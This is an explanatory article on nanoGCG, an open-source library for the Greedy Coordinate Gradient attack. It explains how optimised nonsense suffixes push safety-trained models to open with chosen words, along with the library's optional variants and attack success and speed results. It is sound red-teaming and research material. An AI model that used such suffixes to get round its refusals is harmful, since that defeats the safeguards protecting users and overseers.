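# nanoGCG: Gray Swan AI's open-source implementation of the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack

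## What is nanoGCG, and how does the search it runs work?

nanoGCG is a small open-source Python library for testing how well a language model holds up against automatically generated input. It runs a search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, which attaches a string of nonsense to a prompt and improves the string swap by swap, until the model is likely to begin its reply with words that the tester chose in advance. Researchers mostly point it at models with safety training, to see whether the refusals survive. Gray Swan AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, released the library on 25 July 2024.

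Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the algorithm a year before nanoGCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and put their research code online. Gray Swan's page *Research-First AI Security* lists two of the paper's six authors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, as co-founders. Nine days before it released nanoGCG, Gray Swan (2024) announced its public launch, along with a commercial testing tool and a chat model tuned for safety. In the release post, *nanoGCG* (2024), Gray Swan said it published the code so that other people could build on it and anyone could test a model "against a strong baseline, with minimal setup and effort".

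The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Development was fast for about half a year and then stopped. Safety CLI's *Nanogcg*, an entry in a database of package vulnerabilities, dates version 0.2.2 to 21 October 2024. Version 0.3.0 followed on 9 February 2025, according to DepScope, a service that tracks open-source packages. In April 2026, DepScope listed seven versions, none later than 0.3.0, and no change to the repository since May 2025. The PyPI download page for Gray Swan's *nanoGCG* still offered 0.3.0 in May 2026. That version requires Transformers, the Hugging Face library that loads the models, to be version 4.47.1 or older. Recent models are therefore harder to test, because support for new model designs comes in new Transformers releases.

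### Why text is hard to optimise

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a typical open model of 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train chat models further so that a refusal is the likely continuation of a harmful request. GCG searches for extra tokens, called the suffix, that make some other opening to the reply more likely than the refusal.

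That opening is the target string. Zou and colleagues used an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, because a model that begins its answer this way tends to continue with it. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers and the suffix would then fit only one query. If the target were just the first word, "Sure", a suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

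The search computes gradients through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it needs access to them. It can run on open-weight models, which a tester can download, but not directly on a model that a company offers only through a web interface.

The search is harder for text than for images. Pixels can be changed slightly, so an attacker can follow the gradient and make many small changes that add up to a successful attack. Tokens are discrete, and none lies one per cent of the way from "cup" to "oak". Trying every string is infeasible, since 32,000 tokens in 20 positions make about 10^90 strings. One workaround is to optimise the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, then convert the result back into real tokens. Two methods of this kind, PEZ and GBDA, produced no exact matches in the 2023 tests. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search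 methods on newer models and found both still well behind the best methods.

### The loss

GCG scores a suffix by how improbable the target string is after it. For a prompt with its suffix, x, and a target of H tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁)]

For example, the target might be the harmless phrase "Good morning", treated as two tokens. If the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.5, and "morning" a probability of 0.2 after "Good", the whole target has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If both probabilities were 1, the loss would be zero. The tester can measure the loss in one forward pass through the model by feeding in the target along with the prompt and reading off the probability of each target token.

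Code often divides the sum by the number of target tokens. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*, a module in a separate testing toolkit that shares nanoGCG's option names, does this and would give 1.15 here. The division does not change which suffix scores best, because the target's length is fixed throughout a run.

### One step of the search

Ideally, each step would try every possible one-token swap and keep the best. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would take 640,000 runs of the model per step. This is far too many, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist candidate swaps.

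The gradient needs something continuous to act on. Inside the model, each token selects one row from a table of vectors. The same selection can be written as multiplication by a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then a smooth function of the numbers in that list, even though only lists with a single 1 correspond to real text. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the loss for every vocabulary entry at every suffix position. Writing g(i, v) for the slope at position i and token v, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is:

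L(after) − L(before) ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a)

The term g(i, a) is the same for every replacement at that position, so the search ranks replacements by g(i, b) alone. It keeps the k tokens with the most negative slopes for each position. With k = 256 and 20 positions, there are 5,120 proposed swaps.

The search draws 512 candidates from these. For each one, it picks a random position and a random token from that position's list, then makes the swap in a copy of the current suffix. Draws can repeat, so the 512 candidates cover about 487 different swaps on average. The search then runs the model on the candidates to measure their actual losses. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step begins by computing a new gradient. The new suffix replaces the old one even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

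The gradient is therefore used only to propose candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the true gradient with an estimate from the model's internal state, which takes less compute, and relying on the exact measurement to correct errors. Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison included RAL, a method that uses random numbers in place of the gradient. Its average rank was about 5 among the 14 methods, close to GCG's 4.5. PAL, the same method with a real gradient, ranked about 3. This suggests that the gradient helps, but much of the progress comes from measuring many candidates and keeping the best.

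The random draw also makes runs differ. *ADAPT* (2026), which used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside a model, reported that the same starting prompt could lead to very different results. nanoGCG accepts a random seed, so a tester can reproduce a run.

### A toy example

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens (cup, red, sun, map, oak) and the suffix has two positions, both holding "cup". The target is "Good morning" and the current loss is 2.30, as above. The numbers in this example are invented. The gradient gives these estimates of how each swap would change the loss:

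| Replacement for "cup" | In position 1 | In position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| sun | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| map | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| oak | −0.2 | −0.5 |

With k = 2, the list for position 1 holds "red" and "sun", and the list for position 2 holds "map" and "oak". That makes four proposed swaps. Say the search draws three of them and measures their losses:

| Candidate suffix | Loss the gradient predicts | Measured loss | Probability of "Good morning" |
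|---|---|---|---|
| red cup | 1.10 | 2.53 | 8% |
| cup map | 1.40 | 1.90 | 15% |
| cup oak | 1.80 | 1.39 | 25% |

The candidate with the best gradient estimate, "red cup", turns out worse than the current suffix. The gradient was accurate for a tiny move from "cup" towards "red", but a swap goes the whole way, and the loss curved upwards in between. The search keeps "cup oak", which had the weakest estimate of the four proposals. The draw missed "sun cup", which might have been better still. A later step can propose "sun" again, but its effect may differ because the other position will then hold "oak".

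### AutoPrompt and the 2023 results

Very little of this was new in 2023. HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers, used gradients to choose token swaps. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for writing prompts that draw out knowledge stored in a language model, combined a gradient shortlist with exact measurement. It fixes one position at the start of each step and tries replacements only there, while GCG draws candidates from all positions. In the toy example, an AutoPrompt step on position 1 could choose "red cup" or "sun cup", but not "cup oak". At full size, AutoPrompt's pool has 256 swaps and GCG's has 5,120.

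Zou and colleagues tested the effect of this change by giving both methods 20 tokens, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. Their main measure was the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack works. In the exact-string test, an attack worked if the model output a given harmful string word for word. In the behaviour tests, it worked if the model made a reasonable attempt at a harmful instruction, and a human sometimes had to judge whether it had.

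| Test | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 25% |
| Exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 3% |
| One suffix per behaviour | Vicuna-7B | 99% | 95% |
| One suffix per behaviour | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix for many behaviours, tried on new ones | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix for many behaviours, tried on new ones | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 35% |

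The exact-string rows are the most informative about the search itself, because nobody has to judge whether a reply counts. In those tests, the attack tokens made up the whole user prompt, and the gap between the two methods is very large. The gap nearly disappears in the behaviour tests on Vicuna-7B, because that model is easy to break even with a weaker search. Both models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how current models would fare.

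### What a call takes and returns

According to its documentation, Gray Swan's *nanoGCG* runs the algorithm from the 2023 paper by default. Users can turn on four changes: swapping several tokens at once, keeping a buffer of earlier suffixes, using a different loss function, and screening candidates with a small draft model.

A call has the form `nanogcg.run(model, tokenizer, message, target, config)`. The model must be a Hugging Face model that predicts text from left to right, and the tokenizer converts text into that model's tokens. The message is either one prompt or a whole conversation. The target is the opening that the search tries to make likely in the model's reply, and the config is optional. The search optimises a string that starts as twenty x's. By default this string goes at the end of the prompt, but the tester can put it elsewhere by writing the placeholder `{optim_str}`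 at the chosen spot.

By default, the search excludes tokens with non-ASCII characters and discards any candidate whose tokens change when the tokenizer converts them to text and back. Without the second check, the search could settle on a token sequence that nobody could reproduce by typing the text, because the tokenizer would split the same characters differently. Because the check discards candidates, a step can evaluate fewer than 512 of them.

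The call returns the best string with its loss, and the losses and strings from every step. It does not return a reply from the model or a verdict on whether the attack worked, so a tester who wants an attack success rate (ASR) has to put the string into the prompt, generate a reply and judge it separately. A low loss means the model is likely to open with the target sentence, but it can still decline after that.

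The library also omits the second algorithm in Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, which searches for one suffix that works on many prompts. The algorithm starts with a single prompt and adds another each time the suffix works on all the prompts so far. At every step it sums the gradients across prompts to build the shortlist, then sums the losses, which can come from several models, to choose the winner. This algorithm produced the paper's best-known finding, that suffixes built on open models also worked on some commercial chatbots, and the results in the last two rows of the table above.

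nanoGCG's documented interface has room for one model, one message or conversation, and one target. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, ran into this limit when they wanted a single string that would work across many prompts. They had to modify the library's code so that it added up the loss over all of them.

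## What do the library's optional changes to the algorithm do?

The four changes, all off by default, each alter a different part of the step:

| Change | Setting | Default | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-position swaps | `n_replace` | 1 | How many tokens differ between a candidate and the current suffix |
| Attack buffer | `buffer_size` | 0 | Which suffix the next step starts from |
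| Mellowmax | `use_mellowmax` | False | How the search scores a suffix |
| Probe sampling | `probe_sampling_config` | None | Which candidates the target model measures |

The ideas behind these changes all appeared between January and March 2024. An older copy of Gray Swan's documentation lists only the first three, so probe sampling probably arrived in a later release. It is hard to tell what each idea contributes on its own because, as Ben-Tov and Sharif point out, developers test new GCG variants on different models and settings, often with several changes at once.

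nanoGCG's documentation gives each setting about a line. PandaGuard's module includes the first three changes with the same default values, and its code shows how they work in detail. nanoGCG very likely behaves the same way, though its own code may differ.

### Swapping several tokens at once

Gray Swan credits this change to Haize Labs, a company that builds automated tests for AI systems. Haize Labs published a post about speeding up GCG on 28 March 2024. With `n_replace` set to 3, PandaGuard's code picks three different positions at random for each candidate, then draws a new token for each position from that position's list of 256. The lists still come from a single gradient and the search still evaluates 512 candidates, so a step takes no more computation than before.

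Plain GCG changes one token per step, so it needs at least 20 steps to replace the whole 20-token starting string. Early in the search, many swaps lower the loss. If half of the proposed swaps did so, independently of each other, about 128 of 512 two-swap candidates would contain two improvements, and the search could keep both in one step.

The advantage of swapping two tokens at once shrinks as the suffix improves. If only one proposed swap in 100 still helps, 512 single-swap candidates will include about five improvements. A candidate with two helpful swaps would appear once in 10,000 draws, or about once every 20 steps. A good swap can sometimes outweigh a bad one in the same candidate, but usually the second swap undoes the gain from the first.

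The gradient also becomes a worse guide as more tokens change together. For m swaps, the estimated effect is the sum of the separate estimates:

L(after) − L(before) ≈ [g(i₁, b₁) − g(i₁, a₁)] + … + [g(i_m, b_m) − g(i_m, a_m)]

Each term assumes that every other token stays the same. In the toy example with "cup cup", the gradient estimated that "sun" in position 1 would change the loss by −0.7 and "oak" in position 2 would change it by −0.5. The sum predicts a loss of 1.10 for "sun oak". But the −0.7 was for "sun" followed by "cup", and it could be badly wrong when "oak" follows instead. Two swaps have one such interaction and four have six, in addition to each swap's own error.

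There are also far more double swaps to search, about 12.5 million compared with 5,120 single swaps. A step's 512 draws cover nearly a tenth of the single swaps but only 0.004% of the double swaps.

`n_replace` is an exact count, not an upper limit. The winner in the toy example, "cup oak", changes only one position, so with `n_replace` at 2 the search could have picked it only if the draw for the other position happened to return the token already there. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) pass on advice from Haize Labs to change several tokens early in a run and fewer later. nanoGCG takes one number for the whole run, so following the advice means stopping, lowering the number and restarting from the best string so far. The search method that Jia, Pang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in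 2025 adjusts the number automatically at each step.

### The attack buffer

Plain GCG can move from a good suffix to a worse one and never go back. An attack buffer stores the lowest-loss suffixes found so far, and each step starts from the best one.

Gray Swan credits the buffer to Haize Labs and to Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. Hayase and colleagues were searching against a remote model, paid for each query, and had to add up the loss one target token at a time. Because that running total can only grow, they could drop a candidate once it passed the loss of the worst suffix in the buffer, without paying for the remaining tokens. This was one reason for them to use a buffer, but it doesn't apply to nanoGCG, which gets the loss on every target token at once.

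In PandaGuard's code, when the buffer size is 0, each step's best candidate overwrites the current suffix, as in plain GCG. With any other size, the candidate replaces the buffer's highest-loss entry only if its own loss is lower. The code sorts the buffer and starts the next step from the lowest-loss entry.

With a buffer size of 1, the search never accepts a worse suffix. If a step finds no improvement, the next step starts from the same suffix and draws new random candidates.

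The search always expands the best suffix it has found so far, whatever the buffer's size, so a larger buffer doesn't give it other suffixes to fall back on. Suppose a buffer holds three suffixes with losses of 1.39, 1.80 and 2.30. The search expands the 1.39 suffix and finds a candidate at 1.52, which replaces the 2.30 suffix. The next step expands the 1.39 suffix again. If that yields a candidate at 1.20, the buffer holds 1.20, 1.39 and 1.52, and the search expands the 1.20 suffix next. It never expands the 1.52 suffix, because only the worst entry is ever removed and so a better one always remains.

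So a buffer of 16, the size Yang and colleagues used, differs from a buffer of 1 only at the start. For sizes above 1, PandaGuard's code fills the extra places with random strings of punctuation marks and the letters w to z, measures them all, and starts from the best. The buffer is deliberately used this way in a fork of Gray Swan's library adapted to find replies that a scoring model rates highly. The fork's example sets a buffer of four and supplies four hand-written starting strings.

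To provide real fallback, a buffer would have to remove each suffix after expanding it. The pseudocode from Hayase and colleagues does not do this either, although they describe their buffer as holding the best "unexplored" suffixes.

The buffer uses almost no memory or computing time, but the search can get stuck. Suppose none of the 5,120 single swaps improves the current suffix. Plain GCG would accept a slightly worse suffix and might reach a lower loss from there. With a buffer, the search keeps redrawing from the same 5,120 swaps. After 50 steps without progress, it has tried more than 99% of them, and nearly all the remaining steps are wasted. Turning on multi-position swaps as well makes getting stuck much less likely, since even 250 steps would cover only about 1% of the double swaps.

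PandaGuard's code records the loss of each step's best new candidate, even if the search then rejects that candidate. When the buffer is on, the recorded loss can therefore go up while the suffix stays the same.

### Mellowmax

The ordinary loss weights all target tokens equally, so an improvement on a token the model was going to produce anyway counts as much as the same improvement on the token where the reply goes wrong. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, argued that this is a poor fit when the model always outputs its most likely token, as it did in the competition, because one wrong token changes the rest of the reply. They wanted to concentrate on the least likely target token.

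Taking the maximum of the token losses would do this, but the gradient would then ignore every other token. They used a smooth substitute, mellowmax, which Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed for a different purpose: training systems that learn by trial and error. Write ℓ₁ to ℓ_H for the losses of the H target tokens, each being −ln of that token's probability. Then:

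mm(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_H) = (1/ω) · ln[(exp(ωℓ₁) + … + exp(ωℓ_H)) / H]

The parameter ω, which nanoGCG calls `mellowmax_alpha` and sets to 1 by default, controls how strongly the token with the highest loss influences the result. Token losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0 have an average of 1.07 and a maximum of 3.0. Mellowmax gives 1.16 with ω at 0.1, 2.01 with ω at 1, and 2.89 with ω at 10. At the default, the third token gets about 90% of the gradient's weight, compared with a third under a plain average.

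The average loss is −ln of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With ω at its default of 1, mellowmax is −ln of their harmonic mean, which a single small probability lowers much more.

The two losses can disagree about which candidate is better:

| Candidate | Token losses | Token probabilities | Average loss | Mellowmax (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 3.0 | 90%, 90%, 5% | 1.07 | 2.01 |
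| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 30%, 30%, 30% | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The average ranks A higher, and mellowmax ranks B higher. If the model always picks its most likely token, B is more likely to work, because a token with a probability of 30% can easily be the most likely one at its position, while a token at 5% almost never is.

nanoGCG has a separate setting, `early_stop`, that ends the run when the model's top choices match the target exactly. In PandaGuard's version, any candidate in the step can trigger the stop, but the code returns the string with the lowest loss. With the ordinary loss, a candidate like B could end the run and the tester would get back one like A.

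Mellowmax adds no noticeable computing time. The problem is in how PandaGuard's code applies it, and probably nanoGCG's too. Straznickas and colleagues applied mellowmax to log-probabilities. PandaGuard's code applies it to raw logits with the sign flipped. Logits are the scores that a model gives to every token before converting them to probabilities. A token's probability depends on its own logit and on everyone else's:

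−ln p(t) = ln(sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary) − logit of t

The raw version drops the first term on the right, which accounts for competition from other tokens. Suppose only two tokens matter at some position, the target with a logit of 10 and another token with a logit of 9, so the target's probability is 73%. If a swap raises the target's logit to 12 and the other token's to 14, the target's probability falls to 12% and the true token loss rises from 0.31 to 2.13. But the raw version falls from −10 to −12, which registers as an improvement.

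Mellowmax on raw logits can also put the weight on the wrong token. A target token with a logit of 8 is almost certain if every rival's logit is far lower, while one with a logit of 14 is unlikely if a rival has 16. Mellowmax would give the first token about 400 times as much weight as the second, although the second is the one that makes the target reply unlikely.

Logits and probabilities often rise together, so mellowmax on raw logits may still push the search in a useful direction. But evidence for mellowmax on log-probabilities does not necessarily apply to this version. The reported loss can also be negative, and users cannot convert it into the probability of the target or compare it with the loss from a default run.

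### Probe sampling

Measuring 512 candidates on the target model takes the most computation in each step, and the other three changes don't alter that part. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed filtering out most of the candidates first with a much smaller draft model in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. They mainly used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, as the draft model for target models of about 7 billion.

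A small model's opinion is only useful if it resembles the large model's, so the method checks this at every step:

1. The draft model measures the loss of all 512 candidates. The target model measures a random sample of 32, called the probe set. The search compares how the two models rank those 32.
2. The search keeps the candidates that the draft model ranks best. The more closely the two models agree, the fewer it keeps.
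3. The target model measures the ones it kept. The new suffix is the candidate with the lowest target-model loss, from either the kept group or the probe set.

Zhao and colleagues expected the draft and target models' agreement on 32 candidates to give some indication of their agreement on the other 480, because all the candidates in a step are small variations on the same suffix. Multi-position swaps would weaken this argument, since the candidates would differ more from one another.

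The agreement score α is a rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a probe set of k candidates, where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i:

α = 1 − 3(d₁² + … + d_k²) / [k(k² − 1)]

If two models rank four candidates the same way except that the top two are swapped, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and α is 1 − 6/60, or 0.9. Opposite rankings give 0, and unrelated rankings give about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means the draft model is no help.

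The search keeps (1 − α)B/R candidates, with a minimum of one, where α is the agreement, B is the search width and R controls how hard to filter. With α = 0.8, B = 512 and R = 8, it keeps 0.2 × 512 / 8, or about 13. The search runs the target model on these and the probe set, about 45 candidates in total, and skips the rest.

| Agreement α | Candidates kept | Measured by the target model, with the probe set |
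|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 45 |
| 1 | 1 | 33 |

The target model evaluates at most 96 of the 512 candidates, even when there is no useful agreement between the two models. At an agreement score of 0.5, the draft model's picks are effectively random, and the step amounts to plain GCG with a search width of about 64.

The paper's formula rescales the rank correlation, but the code in its appendix uses the ordinary correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Zhao and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.45 between GPT-2 and Llama 2. On the rescaled measure, that would be slightly worse than chance, and the method would make little sense. They surely measured the ordinary correlation, on which 0.45 is moderate agreement. The formula would also filter out more candidates, leaving about 18 where the code leaves about 35 for the same pair of rankings.

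In Gray Swan's documentation, R defaults to 8, as the paper recommends, but the usage example sets it to 64. Someone who copies the example will keep at most eight candidates, and one or two when agreement is 0.8. Of the values that Zhao and colleagues tried, 64 gave the lowest success rate.

To use probe sampling, the tester has to load a draft model and its tokenizer, and this second model has to score every candidate. Zhao and colleagues found that total memory use stayed about the same with GPT-2 as the draft model, because fewer candidates pass through the large model. In their set-up, draft models with more than a billion parameters needed a second graphics processor. Yang and colleagues note that probe sampling is only worthwhile if the draft model is small and similar to the target model.

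However, it is hard to tell from the agreement score how close a draft model is to the target model. Among the seven draft models that Zhao and colleagues tried with Llama 2, Flan-T5 had the highest average agreement, 0.61, and the lowest success rate. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement, 0.35, and the highest success rate. Part of the reason may be that the search keeps more candidates when agreement is low, about 42 per step for Sheared-LLaMA and 25 for Flan-T5. The target model then evaluates more candidates, which gives the search more chances to find a good one.

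## How much faster is it than the original code?

There appears to be no side-by-side timing of nanoGCG and the 2023 code. Gray Swan AI calls the library fast in its release post but gives no numbers. nanoGCG avoids some computation that a plain implementation would repeat, so it is probably faster, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on typical prompts. Reported speedups for GCG go as high as 38x, but most of the larger ones come from changing the algorithm or its settings.

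Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashRT*, timed nanoGCG, but only against their own faster tool. On Llama-3.1-8B, with four H100 graphics processors available, nanoGCG took between 1,718 and 3,635 seconds per test case, roughly half an hour to an hour. These times are a poor guide to a run on a one-sentence prompt, because the optimised text sat inside very long contexts, averaging up to 18,000 words, and memory was so tight that the search measured one candidate at a time.

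### The same search with less computation

The largest speedup probably comes from the prefix cache, which is on by default. A language model processes text from left to right, using intermediate results from earlier tokens to process later ones. The text before the suffix is identical in all 512 candidates, so nanoGCG computes its intermediate results once and reuses them. For each candidate, the model then only has to process the suffix, any text after it and the target string. Caching doesn't change the losses, apart from rounding.

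Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, measured what such a cache can save. They did not test nanoGCG. They wrote their own version of GCG and ran it on 50 harmful requests with two A100 graphics processors, using no cache, a standard cache, and a shared cache of their own design:

| Model | Minutes: none / standard / shared | Peak memory in GB: none / standard / shared |
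|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 228 / 147 / 146 | 30 / 100 / 27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 221 / 142 / 142 | 35 / 100 / 30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 288 / 151 / 141 | 56 / 58 / 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 211 / 138 / 131 | 34 / 46 / 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 250 / 134 / 135 | 66 / 54 / 42 |

Across all six attacks tested, the shared cache reportedly cut running time by about 40% compared with no cache, and peak memory by about 50% compared with a standard cache. The standard cache was about as fast as the shared one, but it copies the stored results for every candidate in the batch. The shared cache keeps one copy and expands it temporarily, one layer of the model at a time. nanoGCG's documentation mentions a prefix cache but no sharing scheme like this, so the standard-cache figures are the closest guide to its performance. With GCG, the standard cache made runs 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, sometimes while using much more memory.

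The time saving depends on how much text comes before the suffix. The requests in this test set averaged 78 tokens, the suffix had 20 and the targets averaged 93. Caching the request therefore avoids reprocessing 78 of about 191 tokens, or 41%, which is close to the measured time saving. A shorter request would save less. If the tester uses the `{optim_str}` placeholder to put the optimised string at the start of the prompt, there is almost nothing to cache.

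This is also part of why nanoGCG was so slow in the long-context tests. By default, Wang, Yin and colleagues inserted the optimised text in the middle of the document for one of their two kinds of attack, and at the beginning for the other. All the text after it had to go through the model again for every candidate. Their tool recomputes only the 20% of those later tokens that matter most to the target, so its loss is approximate. They report that it was two to seven times faster than nanoGCG, but it also restarted failed searches, which plain nanoGCG did not. It was 2.2 to 4.4 times faster than a version of nanoGCG that had restarts and adjusted the number of swaps during the run.

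Putting the optimised tokens before the request leaves less to cache but can still be quicker overall. Straznickas and colleagues found that runs averaged 64 seconds with the tokens there and 154 seconds with them after the request. They note that the second arrangement needs a longer target, because the target has to restate the request.

### Batches, the token filter and software versions

Graphics processors work fastest on many candidates at once, but a large batch may not fit in memory. nanoGCG first tries to measure all of a step's candidates together. If memory runs out, it halves the batch size and tries again, going from 512 to 256 to 128 until the batch fits. Smaller batches mean more rounds, but the search still measures the same candidates. A tester who knows what size fits can set `batch_size` to avoid the failed attempts.

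Batch size can slightly alter the results, because low-precision arithmetic rounds differently when the batch changes. Straznickas and colleagues saw this in a competition they entered, where their strings produced every required output on their own system but only 97% and 98% on the organisers'. In a GCG run, a small rounding difference can change which of two close candidates is chosen at a step, and the searches then diverge. Even with a fixed seed, a run may not repeat exactly on different hardware.

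The token filter, which drops candidates whose tokens change when the tokenizer converts them to text and back, has a larger effect on the amount of searching. In *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a testing toolbox, researchers at the Technical University of Munich applied nanoGCG's filter to candidates from 3,000 GCG runs, and it dropped 54.7% of them. At that rate, a default step takes less time because it measures about 232 candidates instead of 512. The 2023 code also has a filter, so filtering alone doesn't explain a difference in speed between the two programs.

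nanoGCG's filter also lets some bad candidates through, because it checks the suffix by itself. Suppose the prompt ends in "sun" and the suffix starts with "flower". Each may pass the check alone, but when someone types the whole text, the tokenizer may turn the join into a single token, "sunflower". The model then receives different tokens from the ones the search measured. The toolbox checks the whole conversation and drops 56.4% of candidates. The extra two points sound minor, but they affected 94% of runs, and in some runs the stricter check removed up to 15% more candidates. Together with other corrections to how the toolbox handles tokens, this raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

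The prefix cache may also explain why nanoGCG 0.3.0 requires Transformers 4.47.1 or earlier. The package's requirements don't include a reason for the limit, but Hugging Face has been replacing the older cache format, plain groups of arrays, with dedicated cache objects, and code that passes the old format to a newer model class can fail. If that is the problem, turning off `use_prefix_cache` might get a newer model running, but each step would take longer.

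### Speedups from a different algorithm

Zhao and colleagues timed probe sampling, which uses a small draft model to discard most candidates, on Llama-2-7b-chat with a single A100. They also tried simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse suffix but does so less often as the run goes on:

| Method | Seconds per step | Speedup | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 9.2 | | 69% |
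| With annealing | 2.7 | 3.4x | 68% |
| With probe sampling | 2.6 | 3.5x | 81% |
| With both | 1.6 | 5.6x | 74% |

At these speeds, 500 steps on one prompt take about 77 minutes with plain GCG and 22 minutes with probe sampling.

Gray Swan reports that probe sampling speeds up nanoGCG by up to 2.9x and compares this with the paper's 5.6x. The 5.6x includes annealing, which is not among nanoGCG's documented settings, so the fair comparison is with the 3.5x achieved without annealing. Even that figure depends on the model, since probe sampling alone gave 2.1x on Vicuna-7B. The prefix cache may account for some of the remaining gap, because it speeds up each measurement on the target model and so leaves less time for the draft model to save. For the same reason, multiplying the speedups from caching and probe sampling would overstate their combined effect.

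Zhao and colleagues also compared six values of R, which controls how hard the draft model filters, on 100 prompts that they had set aside for tuning:

| R | 64 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step | 2.01 | 2.31 | 2.60 | 3.02 | 3.41 | 5.19 |
| ASR | 60% | 70% | 85% | 81% | 76% | 79% |

Plain GCG scored 66% on the same prompts. Raising R from the default of 8 to 64, the value in the documentation's usage example, saves 0.6 seconds per step but lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points, a poor trade for anyone who wants a strong test. The 85% success rate at R = 8 is probably slightly high, because Zhao and colleagues chose that setting for its score on these prompts. It scored 81% on the separate test prompts.

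Probe sampling itself probably does not improve the attack. In another experiment on the tuning prompts, Zhao and colleagues enlarged the probe set to include all 512 candidates. The search then evaluates every candidate on the target model and keeps the best, as plain GCG does, but with some extra work. Each step took 9.58 seconds, slightly longer than plain GCG, yet the success rate was 87%, compared with 66% for their plain GCG baseline. Either the two programs differed in some other way or results vary a great deal between runs. If 87% is the right baseline, R = 8 barely lowers the success rate, while R = 64 lowers it by 27 points.

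Haize Labs put a much larger figure in the title of its March 2024 post, *Making a SOTA Adversarial Attack on LLMs 38x Faster*. The post came out four months before nanoGCG, so the 38x does not measure the library's speed. Gray Swan credits Haize Labs with two changes, multi-position swaps and the attack buffer. These could save time only by reaching a good suffix in fewer steps, and the number saved will depend on the model and the target.

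Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Faster-GCG* that their method beats GCG with a tenth of the computation. They redesigned parts of the search, and nanoGCG has no option for their version.

Tuning can make the attack much faster without a new algorithm. Straznickas and colleagues tuned the 2023 paper's default settings for their competition and cut the average time to force a chosen output on one A100 from 120 seconds to 17, a sevenfold speedup. They did not list the settings they changed. Those times are for reaching a successful string, so they can't be compared directly with Zhao and colleagues' seconds per step.

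### A smaller search

The simplest way to finish sooner is to measure fewer candidates. Multiplying the number of steps by the search width gives the maximum for each run:

| Set-up | Steps | Candidates per step | Maximum measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 experiments | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| nanoGCG defaults | 250 | 512 | 128,000 |
| nanoGCG documentation's first example | 500 | 64 | 32,000 |
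| nanoGCG in the *FlashRT* tests | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

So a default nanoGCG run would take half as long as a run from the 2023 paper even if the two programs were equally fast. At Zhao and colleagues' speed for plain GCG, a full 2023 run would take 77 minutes. If time falls in proportion to the work, a default run would take 38 minutes and the documentation's example about 10. Because that example does only an eighth of the work, comparing its time with the original experiments could wrongly suggest that nanoGCG is eight times faster.

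The example also cuts the number of proposed tokens for each position from 256 to 64. A 20-token suffix then has 1,280 possible swaps instead of 5,120, and the search draws 64 of them at each step. According to the revised abstract of *Faster-GCG*, achieving a satisfactory success rate with GCG takes about 256,000 evaluations per harmful request, which is the full 2023 budget.

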